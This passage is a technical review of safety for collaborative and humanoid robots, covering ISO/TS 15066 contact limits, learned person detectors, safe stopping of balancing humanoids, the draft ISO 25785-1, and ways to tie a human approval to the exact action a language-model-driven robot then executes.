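Many robotics researchers complain that the limits make robots too slow. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the resulting speed limit "severely conservative", partly because the standard counts half the robot's moving mass, which is often too high. The mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. For the Franka arm in their test, Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kilograms instead of 5.54. This would raise the allowed speed for a trapped hand from 0.43 to 0.60 metres per second, but for a free hand only from 1.39 to 1.45, because that limit depends mostly on the hand's own small mass. Zanella and colleagues add that in some postures the true mass is higher than the standard's estimate, which makes the standard's speed limit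 too high.

Another complaint is that the limits are based on pain, although safety rules are meant to prevent injury. According to Behrens and colleagues, early studies suggest that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain begins. Since speed is proportional to force in the spring model, a limit at the onset of bruising would allow roughly three times the speed. Zanella and colleagues reply that there is very little data on mild injuries in living people, because most injury data comes from cadavers, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions. Pain is the more cautious choice, and researchers can measure it in volunteers. A limit could also be set between the onset of pain and the onset of injury. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, measured both the onset of pain and the most pain people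 could bear at 29 body sites, though only in 40 healthy men.

Measurements by Behrens and colleagues suggest that some limits are too high even as pain limits. They tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. For slow pressure, they pushed a probe into the skin at 1 millimetre per second until the person released it. For impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum at the person a little faster each time until it hurt. For blunt impacts, they propose a limit of 180 newtons at the base of the spine and 100 newtons at the shoulder joint. Kirschner and colleagues use the corresponding ISO/TS 15066 value of 420 newtons for the back and shoulders. Pain thresholds vary over short distances on the body, so measurements at two spots can't determine the limit for a whole region, but the gap is large. The two values for the back of the hand are much closer, at 250 and 280 newtons.

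The new limits still allow some pain. Behrens and colleagues set them at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, the same percentile used for the Mainz-based pressure limits, so three quarters of people would feel slight pain by the time contact reached the limit. The results also differ by sex at many body sites. For a slow, blunt press on the upper arm, their model gives a limit of about 100 newtons for a workforce that is 70 percent male, but about 75 newtons for a group of women.

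The spring model can also mispredict contact forces. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial robot arms into a force gauge at the speeds the model permits for a trapped hand, which should have produced a peak force of around 280 newtons. One arm, a Techman TM5, reached 427 newtons near the centre of its working area and 292 further out. When they set up the gauge to imitate a person's back, the arms produced well under the permitted 420 newtons. The model was therefore too lenient for the hand, which is probably the part a bench robot is most likely to hit, and too strict for the back. Kirschner and colleagues think a better model would have to include how quickly each robot senses contact and brakes.

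They also found that the definitions in ISO/TS 15066 conflict. Many collaborative arms pull back as soon as they detect a collision, so a hand may be trapped for only a fraction of a second. Under one definition this is a lasting contact because the hand cannot recoil, but under another it is brief. An engineer who chose the second definition and also used the mass of a free hand would calculate a speed of 1.39 metres per second for a trapped hand. Kirschner and colleagues did not run the test because they expected forces above 500 newtons at such speeds, more than their gauge could take.

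Measuring the force at each likely contact point avoids these errors, but Kirschner and colleagues estimate that it takes a little over five hours for three contact points and two parts of the body. A site would have to repeat the measurements after every change to the cell. To save time, they propose using maps of the forces already measured for a robot arm at different speeds and contact points, so that engineers can start their tests near the right speed.

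### Combining the two methods

A robot that always moves at a contact-safe speed wastes time when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier systems that run the robot at full speed while people are far away and slow it to a contact-safe speed when someone approaches.

Bricher and Müller built a system of this kind for a robot that tightened screws on an engine block beside a worker. Their best learned detector, which located individual parts of the body, shortened the robot's cycle by more than 15 percent compared with a laser scanner, and by up to 35 percent compared with a robot that always moved slowly. The test involved one person, one task and ten repetitions per method, so it is uncertain how much the cycle would shorten in other settings.

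### A learned monitor in a motor factory

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a learned monitor on a working production line. The researchers, who work for the South Korean robot company Neuromeka, installed a two-armed robot in its Pohang factory to insert and solder the cables of electric motors. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes with no fence around it, while workers came over to load parts and collect finished motors.

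A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, scanned the cell from one corner. Ten times a second, a neural network used its readings to estimate which 5-centimetre cubes of space contained something other than the robot. If more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone around the robot's working area was occupied, the robot stopped. If only the surrounding slow-down zone was occupied, the robot slowed to 70 percent of normal speed. The slow-down zone extended 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table.

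To estimate how much this protection slowed the robot, Kim and colleagues recorded the lidar data and robot motions during the production of 10 motors with workers present. They then replayed the recording under different rules and compared each result with that of a robot that never slowed down.

| Rule | Extra production time | Extra time on a 159-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor with slow-down and stop zones | 9% | 14 s |
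| Stop zones that grow and shrink with the robot's speed | 11% | 17 s |
| Full stop when anything comes within 0.2 m of the table | 23% | 37 s |

The comparison probably overstates the learned monitor's advantage. The fixed-margin rule stopped the robot every time, while the learned monitor often only slowed it, so some of the difference comes from slowing instead of stopping and not from better detection. A conventional scanner with its own slow-down zone would have made a fairer comparison. The replay also assumes that workers would have moved the same way whatever the robot did.

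The result for the variable stop zones depends on Kim and colleagues' optimistic assumption that the robot stops in 0.01 seconds. Their values give a stop distance of about half a metre for a slow-moving part of the arm, and a stopping time of 0.1 seconds would add 0.18 metres. They also allowed 0.1 seconds for the system to react, which is one full interval between readings. If someone moves just after a reading, nearly all of that time may pass before the network receives new data.

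Kim and colleagues also checked the energy of a possible collision at the reduced speed. The faster arm carried at most 0.295 joules, which is below the limits they used for a hand (0.49 joules), the arms and the torso, but 2.7 times the limit for the head (0.11 joules). They considered a blow to the head unlikely because the tools stay between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, but a worker who bends down could easily have their head at that height. Slowing to 43 percent of normal speed instead of 70 would bring the energy down to the head limit. The check covers only blunt contact with a person who is free to move, so it leaves out injuries from the soldering iron that one of the arms holds.

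The largest gap in the evidence is how reliably the monitor detects people. The network was trained on simulations in which moving boxes stood in for people. The real recordings, less than eight minutes in total, showed the cell with nobody in it and were used to reduce false alarms. This could make the network more likely to overlook a real person, but the replay measured only lost time, not missed detections. The monitor may also briefly miss small intrusions. The robot stops only when about nine of the roughly 8,900 cubes in the stop zone are occupied, and a few fingers reaching over the edge could fill fewer. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

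### Moving around a person instead of stopping

A robot could also steer around people and keep working. *SplatCtrl* (Jain and Choi, 2026) describes a system developed at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories that represents everything the depth cameras see as thousands of small spheres and updates them continuously. A controller uses the distance to the nearest surfaces to adjust the arm's joint speeds more than 100 times a second.

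Jain and Choi ran a pilot study with eight people, who each did four trials. They compared a robot arm that avoided people with one that stopped whenever a person entered its workspace and waited until they had left. The arm carried a cube to a bowl while a person sorted a pile of cubes in the same area. Jain and Choi report that the avoiding robot finished sooner, kept a greater average distance from the person and avoided collisions in every trial.

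The time saving is plausible, but a robot that has to wait for someone to leave will do badly whenever that person's job is inside its workspace. A robot that slowed down as people approached would have been a harder comparison. Average distance is also a poor measure of safety here, because a robot that has stopped close to someone lowers the average without putting them in much danger. The smallest distance while the robot was moving would be a better measure. There were also only 32 trials. Even if the avoiding robot had performed all of them without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

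The controller also gives avoidance a high priority but can relax it when it conflicts with other goals, and it does not account for the object in the gripper. The safety margin in the tests with stationary obstacles was 2 centimetres, whereas even the slow robot in the distance table needs 66 centimetres to guarantee that it stops before a walking person reaches it. Such avoidance can reduce how often a robot has to stop, but the robot still needs a separate protective stop for when avoidance fails.

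### What a learned detector must show

A learned detector performs a safety function if people could get hurt when it misses someone. Bricher and Müller point to two functional-safety standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, which require evidence about worst-case delays, hardware faults and how many of its own dangerous faults the system can detect, so reporting the detector's average accuracy is not enough.

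The delay needs a firm upper limit because the required separation distance depends directly on it. Bricher and Müller timed four types of detector for 300 seconds each and used the longest delay. The resulting allowance for human movement stayed under 1.4 metres, which at walking speed corresponds to a delay of just under 0.9 seconds. Five minutes of measurements can miss a rare slow response, such as when the computer is busy with another task.

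Position errors need a limit too. When checked against a motion-capture system, the whole-body detectors measured depth to within 10 centimetres for a person less than 4 metres from the camera. At 6 metres, errors for some body parts exceeded half a metre. Outstretched arms were difficult to locate when the person was sitting far away, and one detector missed the person entirely in certain poses.

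Missed detections matter most when they come in a row. At ten readings a second, one missed reading lets a walking person come 16 centimetres closer, while ten in a row let them come 1.6 metres closer, which is more than the separation distance in the first worked case. A detector that misses 1 percent of readings at random may therefore be much safer than one that misses only 0.1 percent but does so entirely when someone is crouching behind a pallet. Tests should score each whole approach rather than each reading, and should include people who are kneeling, partly hidden, carrying large objects or wearing unusual clothes.

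It's very hard to show the required reliability through testing alone. Performance level *d* allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To support that rate with 95 percent confidence, a team would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, such as 1,000 robots running for 3,000 hours each. A perfect record over the 5 hours and 10 minutes in the motor factory would only support a failure rate below about 0.6 per hour. Reliable components would not be enough either, because a network can overlook a person even when every component works perfectly.

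A separate check must also detect when the system's input is no longer valid and stop the robot, because the network may keep reporting an empty workspace if something covers the camera or the image freezes. Sending the detector's output through safety-rated hardware does not correct its errors. In Bricher and Müller's cell, a safety controller received the speed limit from ordinary software and passed it to the robot as a safe signal. The controller can ensure that the signal arrives, but it cannot check whether the detector missed someone.

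For now, a builder can leave the protective stop to a certified scanner and use the learned detector only to slow the robot further. If the detector misses a person, the robot is no less safe than it would be with the scanner alone. But this design gives up most of the time savings in these studies, which came from letting the detector keep the robot moving when a conventional scanner would have slowed or stopped it.

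## Stopping a robot that must keep its balance

Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but a humanoid robot that loses power falls over and can hit people or objects nearby. Builders therefore need another way to stop it, and a way to tell when that method will work.

### Why cutting the power causes a fall

A robot's feet can push against the floor but cannot pull on it. The robot stays up by constantly adjusting where and how hard each foot presses. Without power, it behaves roughly like a pole standing on its end. If $\theta$ is its lean from vertical, $\ell$ the height of its centre of mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, then

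$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta$$

The further the robot leans, the faster the lean grows. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall, with its mass concentrated 0.9 metres above the floor, would hit the floor about 1.1 seconds after losing power at a 5-degree lean. Its head would be moving at nearly 8 metres per second. A real robot's knees would fold and its gears would resist, so it would probably land closer to its feet, but anyone within about 1.7 metres is at risk. The protective separation distance allows for the robot's travel while braking but doesn't include its reach when it topples.

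*Built for the Real World*, by Agility Robotics, describes an early safety upgrade to the company's humanoid robot, Digit. The upgrade added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell if communication between them failed. Stopping when the signal is lost is the normal precaution for a wireless stop button, but here it created a new danger.

None of the three stop categories suits a standing humanoid. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the robot falls. A category 1 stop cuts power after the robot comes to a standstill, so it still falls unless it has reached a posture it can hold without power. A category 2 stop keeps the robot powered and standing but does not qualify as an emergency stop. The backup timer in a category 1 stop is also hard to set, because a short timer may cut power while the robot is still lowering itself to the floor, and a long one leaves a malfunctioning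 robot powered for longer.

### Fallback controllers and postures

The alternative is a fallback controller, a simpler program that takes over from the main one and brings the robot to a safe posture while the power stays on. If the robot is walking, it may have to take another step before it can stop. In the simplest model of walking, a robot moving at speed $v$ must place a foot ahead of its centre of mass by

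$$d = v\sqrt{\ell/g}$$

Engineers call this spot the capture point. For the robot above, walking at 1 metre per second, it is about 0.3 metres ahead. If a pallet or someone's foot is there, the robot has to step somewhere else and may need more than one step to stop.

A balanced stand is the quickest posture to reach and needs little room, but the robot can hold it only under power. Crouching makes a later fall shorter. Kneeling or sitting can put the robot in a position that it holds without power, which makes a true category 1 stop possible. However, getting down takes time and clear floor space, and folding legs can trap a hand. A robot carrying a heavy box also has to handle the box safely as it lowers itself.

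### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Someone may press the stop button at any moment, so a builder needs to know when the fallback will work. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict this. Ding and Cui, two of the Siemens engineers who built the humanoid cell with the cubes, co-wrote the paper.

They define the stoppability of a state $x$ (the robot's posture, motion and position at one instant) as a probability:

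$$V(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches its stopping posture in time, and stays safe until then} \mid x)$$

The robot is safe while it keeps its balance, hits nothing it should not hit and stays within its joint limits. A state $x$ counts as stoppable if $V(x)$ is at least a chosen threshold $\alpha$. A better fallback controller makes more states stoppable. The fallback controller used here brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a set position, without taking the surroundings into account.

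The task was to pick an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. To label a state, the researchers placed a simulated robot in it, started the fallback controller and recorded whether the stop succeeded. Each label costs a complete simulated stop, and most states are easy ones that teach the network little. They therefore trained the network in rounds. After each round they looked for the kinds of states where its errors were largest, and drew the next samples from a mixture:

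$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{task}}(x) + \beta\,p_{\text{hard}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of states in ordinary work, $p_{\text{hard}}$ is the distribution of only the difficult states, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. In practice, the difficult stretches of each run were sampled densely and the rest sparsely.

| Training method | Task runs | Simulated stops | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
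|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, at the start | 3 | 715 | 93.8% | 70.0% |
| Targeted, after 17 further rounds | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Uniform sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

Targeted sampling came close to the best result with about 42 percent fewer simulated stops. Its advantage over the 30-run version is harder to interpret, because the targeted network was also trained on 24 more runs of the task. A fairer comparison would have used about 7,300 uniform samples spread over all 54 runs.

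In the larger uniform sample, 28.7 percent of states were unstoppable, which means that pressing the button at a random moment in this simulated task would have caused a collision or a fall more than a quarter of the time. Sun and colleagues explain that the typical failure was a collision of the upper body while the legs stayed still. The results are therefore better evidence about arms hitting equipment than about loss of balance.

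Higher friction between the robot and the floor made falls more of a problem. The feet gripped instead of slipping slightly, so hard braking could tip the robot over the edge of a foot. The network recognized 74.7 percent of unstoppable states, down from 88.8 percent, while changes to joint damping and motor settings made almost no difference. Unstoppable states that the network wrongly classified as stoppable rose from about 3 to 9 percent of all states tested. A new rubber mat could plausibly have this effect in a real factory.

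### Using the prediction while the robot works

At run time, the network would continuously score the robot's current state, and a score on the wrong side of the threshold would trigger the fallback before anyone pressed a button. A stricter threshold catches more unstoppable states but raises many more false alarms. At the strictest setting in the simulations, the network caught 99.4 percent of unstoppable states but raised a false alarm in 38 percent of stoppable ones. At the loosest, it raised a false alarm in about 1 percent of stoppable states but missed 18 percent of unstoppable ones.

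This kind of trigger works only if it acts early, because the fallback is likely to fail if it starts once the robot is already in an unstoppable state. The scores showed the most danger during picking and placing, so a robot that obeyed the rule strictly might stop before every pick and never finish the job. It could instead finish the pick and then stop, which is reasonable when a supervisor cancels a task but not when someone is in danger. It is probably better to improve the fallback, for example by having the robot withdraw its hands from the conveyor before it moves its arms to their final position. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest a recovery movement that first brings the robot back to a stoppable state.

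The researchers also tested the network on data from a real Unitree G1, a small humanoid with 29 joints. The robot performed the task with virtual equipment displayed through an augmented-reality headset, to avoid real collisions. The researchers then replayed the recorded states in the simulator and simulated a stop from them. On five runs that the network had not seen, it correctly identified 94.1 percent of unstoppable states and 70.0 percent of stoppable ones. These figures measure agreement with the simulator from realistic starting states, not how often a physical G1 would survive a stop. The researchers leave connecting the network to a switch that triggers the fallback for future work.

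Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that detecting more than 99 percent of unstoppable states satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade in IEC 61508 roughly comparable to performance level *d*. This doesn't follow, because SIL 2, like level *d*, limits dangerous failures per hour of operation, including those of sensors and computers. The 99 percent is a share of simulated states, and it doesn't account for hardware faults or the chance that the fallback fails from a state the network approved.

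The network also applies to only one task in one known environment. If a person steps up beside the robot, it may no longer be able to stop safely, even though its posture hasn't changed. A builder could use such a network during design to find the moments when a stop is most likely to fail, long before trusting it to protect anyone.

### How Agility's Digit behaves near people

Agility later moved the safety controller on board Digit and added a category 1 stop and a pendant that staff can use to intervene. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the stop keeps the actuators powered until the robot can halt without falling. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level *d*. Even so, Agility concluded that these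 measures were not enough to protect people nearby and kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it intends to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses new sensors and AI software to detect people and can respond by stopping or sitting down. It also gives visual and sound signals before it moves. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. The robot can also move out of the way or stand still, depending on the kind of human presence it detects.

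It makes sense for the robot to lower itself early, because a robot that is low can do less harm if something else goes wrong. But the person has to be far enough away when the movement starts. If lowering took two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would come 3.2 metres closer, and the sensors may not detect a person coming around a blind corner that early. Digit 5 can carry about 23 kilograms, so a buyer should ask for the lowering time both with a full load and with empty hands.

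Agility calls its goal cooperative safety. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Melonee Wise, the company's chief product officer, explained that this means a person and a robot can be in the same place but do not handle the same object. Wise counted "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids at the time. Digit 5 may become the first, but the public evidence so far consists mostly of company statements and a staged video. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Those hours are useful evidence of how well the robots walk and lift, but they provide little evidence of how safely Digit 5 will behave without barriers, because the earlier models worked behind them.

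The certification was also unfinished in 2026, when NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for Digit's human detection, described the process. NVIDIA's own inspection laboratory was checking Digit's safety software and AI components "before final third-party certification". The laboratory is an accredited inspection body, but NVIDIA has an interest in the product, and an outside agency still has to certify the complete system. NVIDIA rates the safety section of its chip as capable of SIL 3, one grade above SIL 2. That rating covers the chip hardware, but not the network that recognises people or the legs that lower the robot.

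Marketing can blur these differences. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* advertises "safe, certified fleets", but the evidence it describes is an audit with on-site checks for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. Such an audit can find real problems, but it does not establish how often the stop function may fail.

*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility's humanoid robot Digit 5 will ship in 2027. It also reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a safety pendant that lets a person stop the robot. A stop triggered by the pendant still depends on Digit keeping its balance.

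Other companies are trying different sensors. The Italian company Generative Bionics, for example, covers its Gene.01 humanoid with a skin that senses force, contact and nearby objects. This could help a robot detect that it is about to kneel on someone's foot, which cameras in its head might miss. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) puts the first shipyard tests in early 2027.

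### ISO 25785-1, the planned standard

Existing standards do not fully cover robots that balance actively. According to BSI's proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the industrial robot standards do not cover the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard does not cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ISO defines its subject as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged and four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. Agility's Wise prefers this description to "humanoid", which leaves open whether the robot must have legs or two arms. The standard applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction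 are solely under an operator's control, but would apparently still cover a robot that normally drives itself and allows a takeover. A planned second part will cover how companies install these robots for particular applications.

The draft is still at an early stage. ISO's comment period on a working draft ended on 21 June 2025, and by mid-2026 the project had reached stage 30.20, in which committee members review a committee draft. A wider vote on a draft international standard normally comes next, followed by final approval and publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began on 9 January 2026. In early December 2026, Robotics & Automation News still described international standards for humanoids as under development. Counterpoint Research expected companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoids that year. Automation World reported in mid-2025 that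 the standard was expected within four years, so Digit 5 will probably reach customers before the standard is finished.

Robot makers play a large part in writing the standard. Agility proposed it, and Tech Briefs lists employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics, along with an industry association representative, among the leaders of the US delegation. The companies know these machines better than almost anyone, but they also have products to sell, and a rule based on one posture would favour those whose robots can already adopt it.

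Builders have not agreed on what posture a robot should take when stopped. The Siemens cell and the G1 study both leave the robot standing under power, whereas Digit 5 can sit. If the standard counts standing under power as a safe state, it will need to specify how reliable the balancing software must be. Otherwise, every robot will need a way to lower itself, including when it is carrying something or has no free floor around it.

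In 2025, Wise listed seven unsolved problems, including how a robot should respond to a hazard, control its load and detect people. Wheeled mobile robots mostly stay safe by keeping away from everything. A humanoid has to touch things to be useful, so its sensors must distinguish the box it should pick up from a person's hand resting on that box.

Research offers limited help with the standard. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standardisation.

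China is preparing its own rules, which would be mandatory, unlike an ISO standard. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a week of consultation on plans for several national humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. The consultation is about whether to start these projects, and the technical requirements will come later.

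## Approval before action, and tying it to what is executed

An approval gate requires a person to approve an action before the robot moves, which avoids the risks of stopping it partway. The gate protects people only if the robot then performs the approved action and the situation has not changed in the meantime.

### From the planner to the motors

Qin and colleagues put a series of checks between a robot's planner and its motors. The planner can only submit requests, and every request goes through the same checks. For the robot that fetches a part from a workshop bench, a request might name the grasping skill, the part and the position of the gripper.

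The checks rely on a machine-readable description of each skill. The example for grasping has these entries:

| Entry | Value for grasping | What the software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Object, grasp position | Compares them with the site's limits |
| Preconditions | Object visible, arm ready | Confirms them before the start |
| Postcondition | Object secured | Confirms it at the end |
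| Permission | Manipulation | Checks that the request has this authority |
| Risk | Medium | Helps decide whether to involve a person |
| Rollback | Release and retract | Uses it if the grasp fails |
| Allowed settings | Simulation; real robots with a guard | Refuses the skill anywhere else |

The first check, admission, considers the skill as a whole. It tests whether the skill exists, whether the request has the necessary permission, and whether the current setting allows it. Admission can accept the request, reject it, defer it until conditions change, or escalate it to a person. The second check, the policy check, compares the actual values, such as force, speed and location, with the site's rules. It can allow, modify, deny or escalate the request. Modifying a request saves time because the software can slow a grasp without making the planner start again.

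If either check escalates the request, or if the site always requires approval for that kind of action, a person sees the proposed action, why it needs approval and information about the risk. They should see the request as it stands after any modification, because otherwise the robot might move at a different speed from the one they approved. Once the person accepts, the software starts the skill and monitors its progress.

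If a skill's description contains a mistake, such as a developer rating a dangerous grasp as low risk, the software may never refer the action to a person. The design is also vague about what the person has agreed to. In Qin and colleagues' formula, the human decision depends on the skill, the current rules and the sensor readings, but not on the skill's parameters. A builder who followed the formula literally would record that someone approved a grasp without recording which one.

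### How quickly an approval goes out of date

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly station where a language-model planner proposes restarting a stopped conveyor. The model takes about a second to produce the proposal, which may then wait for an operator's confirmation. If someone pauses the line during that wait to clear a jam, the confirmed command is still well formed, but it would start the conveyor while a person is working on it.

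Even short delays can be dangerous. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports results from RT-Safe, which tests robots in two kinds of simulation, one that pauses while the model computes and one that keeps moving. The robots completed about as many tasks either way (91.3 percent with pauses and 94.1 percent without). But without pauses, collisions were 12.3 times as common, and the share of runs completed without any safety event fell from 19.8 to 0.7 percent. Those delays came from the model alone, and a person who has to read a request and look at the bench will usually take longer.

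*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied automatic approval in five simulated computer systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of approvals that were correct when given had become wrong eight simulation steps later. The paper measures an approval's age from the observation it was based on, which for a robot is usually a camera image. If a person takes four seconds to answer, the approval is already four seconds old when they give it.

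They also estimate how long each approval will stay valid:

$$\delta = \min\left(\delta_{\max},\ \frac{m}{\text{vol}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the distance between the current reading and the limit, $\text{vol}$ is the average recent change in the reading per step, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a fixed maximum. Rejecting approvals older than $\delta$ cut the share that expired before use to 0–1.8 percent, though this may partly be due to rejecting many approvals that were still valid.

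The estimate works badly for people, who can start moving suddenly. Suppose a grasp is acceptable only while nobody is within 0.7 metres of the part, and a person is 1.5 metres away. If they have been approaching at 0.1 metres per second, the formula makes the approval valid for 8 seconds. If they have been standing still, the approval is valid for the maximum time. But at a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, they could cross the remaining 0.8 metres in half a second. An expiry time short enough to rule this out would leave the approver no time to answer, so the robot also needs to check the scene again just before it moves.

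### What an approval should be tied to

Approval binding ties the person's answer to one exact action, robot, state and time. For the grasp at the bench, an engineer might use these fields:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action and parameters | Grasp this part, at this position, at up to 0.25 m/s and 20 N | A grasp of another part, or a faster or harder one |
| Robot and software | This arm and gripper, with these software and controller versions | Use of the approval after an update or a gripper change |
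| Observed state | Part in place, gripper empty, nobody within 0.7 m | Movement based on an old picture of the bench |
| Plan version | The current order for the part | A grasp for an order that someone has cancelled |
| Approver | The person responsible for this bench | A forged approval, or one from the wrong person |
| Expiry | 8 seconds after the camera image | Use of an approval that has been waiting too long |
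| Number of uses | One attempt | A second grasp on the same approval |

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, built many of these fields into a digital permit for a simulated 30-tonne excavator that can take its instructions from a language model. They call the permit a lease and write it as

$$L = \mathrm{MAC}_{K}\big(n,\ r,\ H(a),\ H(T),\ H(x_0),\ H(M),\ C,\ B_\rho,\ t_0,\ t_e\big)$$

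$H$ is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of its input changes. The lease contains hashes of the action $a$, the complete planned motion $T$, the measured state of the machine $x_0$ and the operator's current rules for the job $M$. $C$ is the operator's permission, which the operator can withdraw. $B_\rho$ is how far the joints may drift before the start, $t_0$ and $t_e$ are the times of issue and expiry, and $n$ and $r$ identify the lease and the request. The MAC is an authentication code that requires the secret key $K$, so the planner can't forge or change a lease.

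Checking a motion's fingerprint can catch a substitution that a list of allowed actions would miss. In one test, the researchers swapped the approved dumping motion for another that the rules would have permitted on its own. Gateways that checked only the rules and the physics allowed the swap. The gateway that used the lease blocked it because the fingerprints did not match, and the excavator then dumped its load at the approved site.

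The lease's snapshot $x_0$ covers the excavator's joint angles and the position of its base, but not the people nearby. If a worker walked into the dumping area after approval, every fingerprint would still match. A robot at a shared bench also needs conditions about people, so the table above includes them under the observed state.

Evidence on tying approvals to a particular robot and software version is thinner. In the forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a developer presents RLSOK, a tool that compares a robot's current setup with the approved one before each command. In a test with mock hardware, the developer replaced the active motion controller with another for the same joints, and the tool's verdict changed from "would allow" to "would block". The tool sent no commands, so the test shows only that it detected the change. The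 check is still sensible, because a grasp approved as harmless could become dangerous with a stronger gripper.

The system also needs an explicit rule that each approval can be used only once. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, compares approval systems for software agents and finds that some approvals cover one action, while others cover a category of commands for a session. On a robot, a single approval of the second kind, given in the morning, could authorise every grasp until the end of the shift.

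### The check just before movement

In *HGC*, Majid separates approving an action from sending the command. Approval gives the action one right to be sent. Just before sending the command, the software checks the approval and the current authority again, then marks the right as used. If the software crashes after that, the right stays used, even though the command may never have gone out. In *Faramesh* (2026), another design for software agents, a person's approval similarly becomes one of the facts used when the software evaluates the request again, rather than starting the action.

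Majid's paper presents a design but no implementation or measurements. For *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested EffectMatch, a related system for software agents. In their main example, someone approves marking an invoice as paid, and the company then blocks the supplier. The approval no longer works because EffectMatch ties it to the state of the task when it was given. EffectMatch also ties the approval to its source, the version of the plan, an expiry time and a single execution.

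Zhang and colleagues removed these protections one at a time. Without the single-use rule, all 20 replayed approvals caused a duplicate action. Without the link between the permit and the result the software had checked, all 20 attempts to swap in a different result succeeded. The full system blocked every replay and swap. The 20 runs in each test had the same outcome, so they show that each rule prevents a different fault, but not how often such faults would occur in practice.

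With some databases, EffectMatch also makes the changes provisionally, compares them with what the person approved, and discards them if they differ. A robot can't copy this protection because it can't close its gripper provisionally. It can check afterwards whether it has secured the part, but by then any harm has been done, so the conditions before movement matter more for a robot.

These conditions also need some tolerance. The simulated excavator's joints drifted by up to 0.0033 radians during a delay of about a second between approval and movement, so a rule requiring exactly the same state would have rejected all 52 delayed movements. Heydari Shahna and colleagues allowed a drift of roughly 0.1 radians, based mainly on how much room the joints and hydraulic cylinders had left. On a bench robot with its gripper 0.8 metres from the joint, the same drift would move the gripper 8 centimetres,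 far too much near someone's fingers. Each site needs a tolerance based on what is close to the robot.

A similar problem arises when software cancels an approval because something has changed. If relevant updates arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$, and the check takes place a time $\Delta$ after validation, D'Agati and colleagues give the chance of cancelling a valid command as

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

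Suppose the delay is 50 milliseconds. If every sensor update counts as a change and 20 arrive each second, the software will cancel 63 percent of valid commands. If only changes in the approved conditions count, such as someone crossing the 0.7-metre line, and these happen once every ten seconds, it will cancel about 0.5 percent.

Where the last check runs also matters. D'Agati and colleagues tested checks that used a copy of the machine's state, and a pause could always occur between the check and the command's effect. Only a check inside the controller that owned the state prevented this, because it read the state and started the action in the same program cycle. A robot's controller can do this for its own joints and gripper, but not for a person's position, which comes from separate sensors and is always slightly old.

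### When someone leans over the bench

The earlier example of the person at the bench, with times added, shows how these fields work together. At zero seconds, a camera image shows a clear bench. The person accepts the grasp at the left edge at five seconds and leans back over that edge at six seconds. The arm is ready to move at 6.5 seconds.

The approval does not expire until the eight-second mark, and the part, robot and software are all unchanged. An approval that covered only those fields would let the arm reach towards the person. Because this approval also includes a condition about people, the last check finds someone within 0.7 metres and the approval lapses before the arm moves. When the bench is clear, the robot should take a new picture and make a new request. It should not start on the old approval as soon as the person straightens up, because they may have moved the part or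 left a tool in the way.

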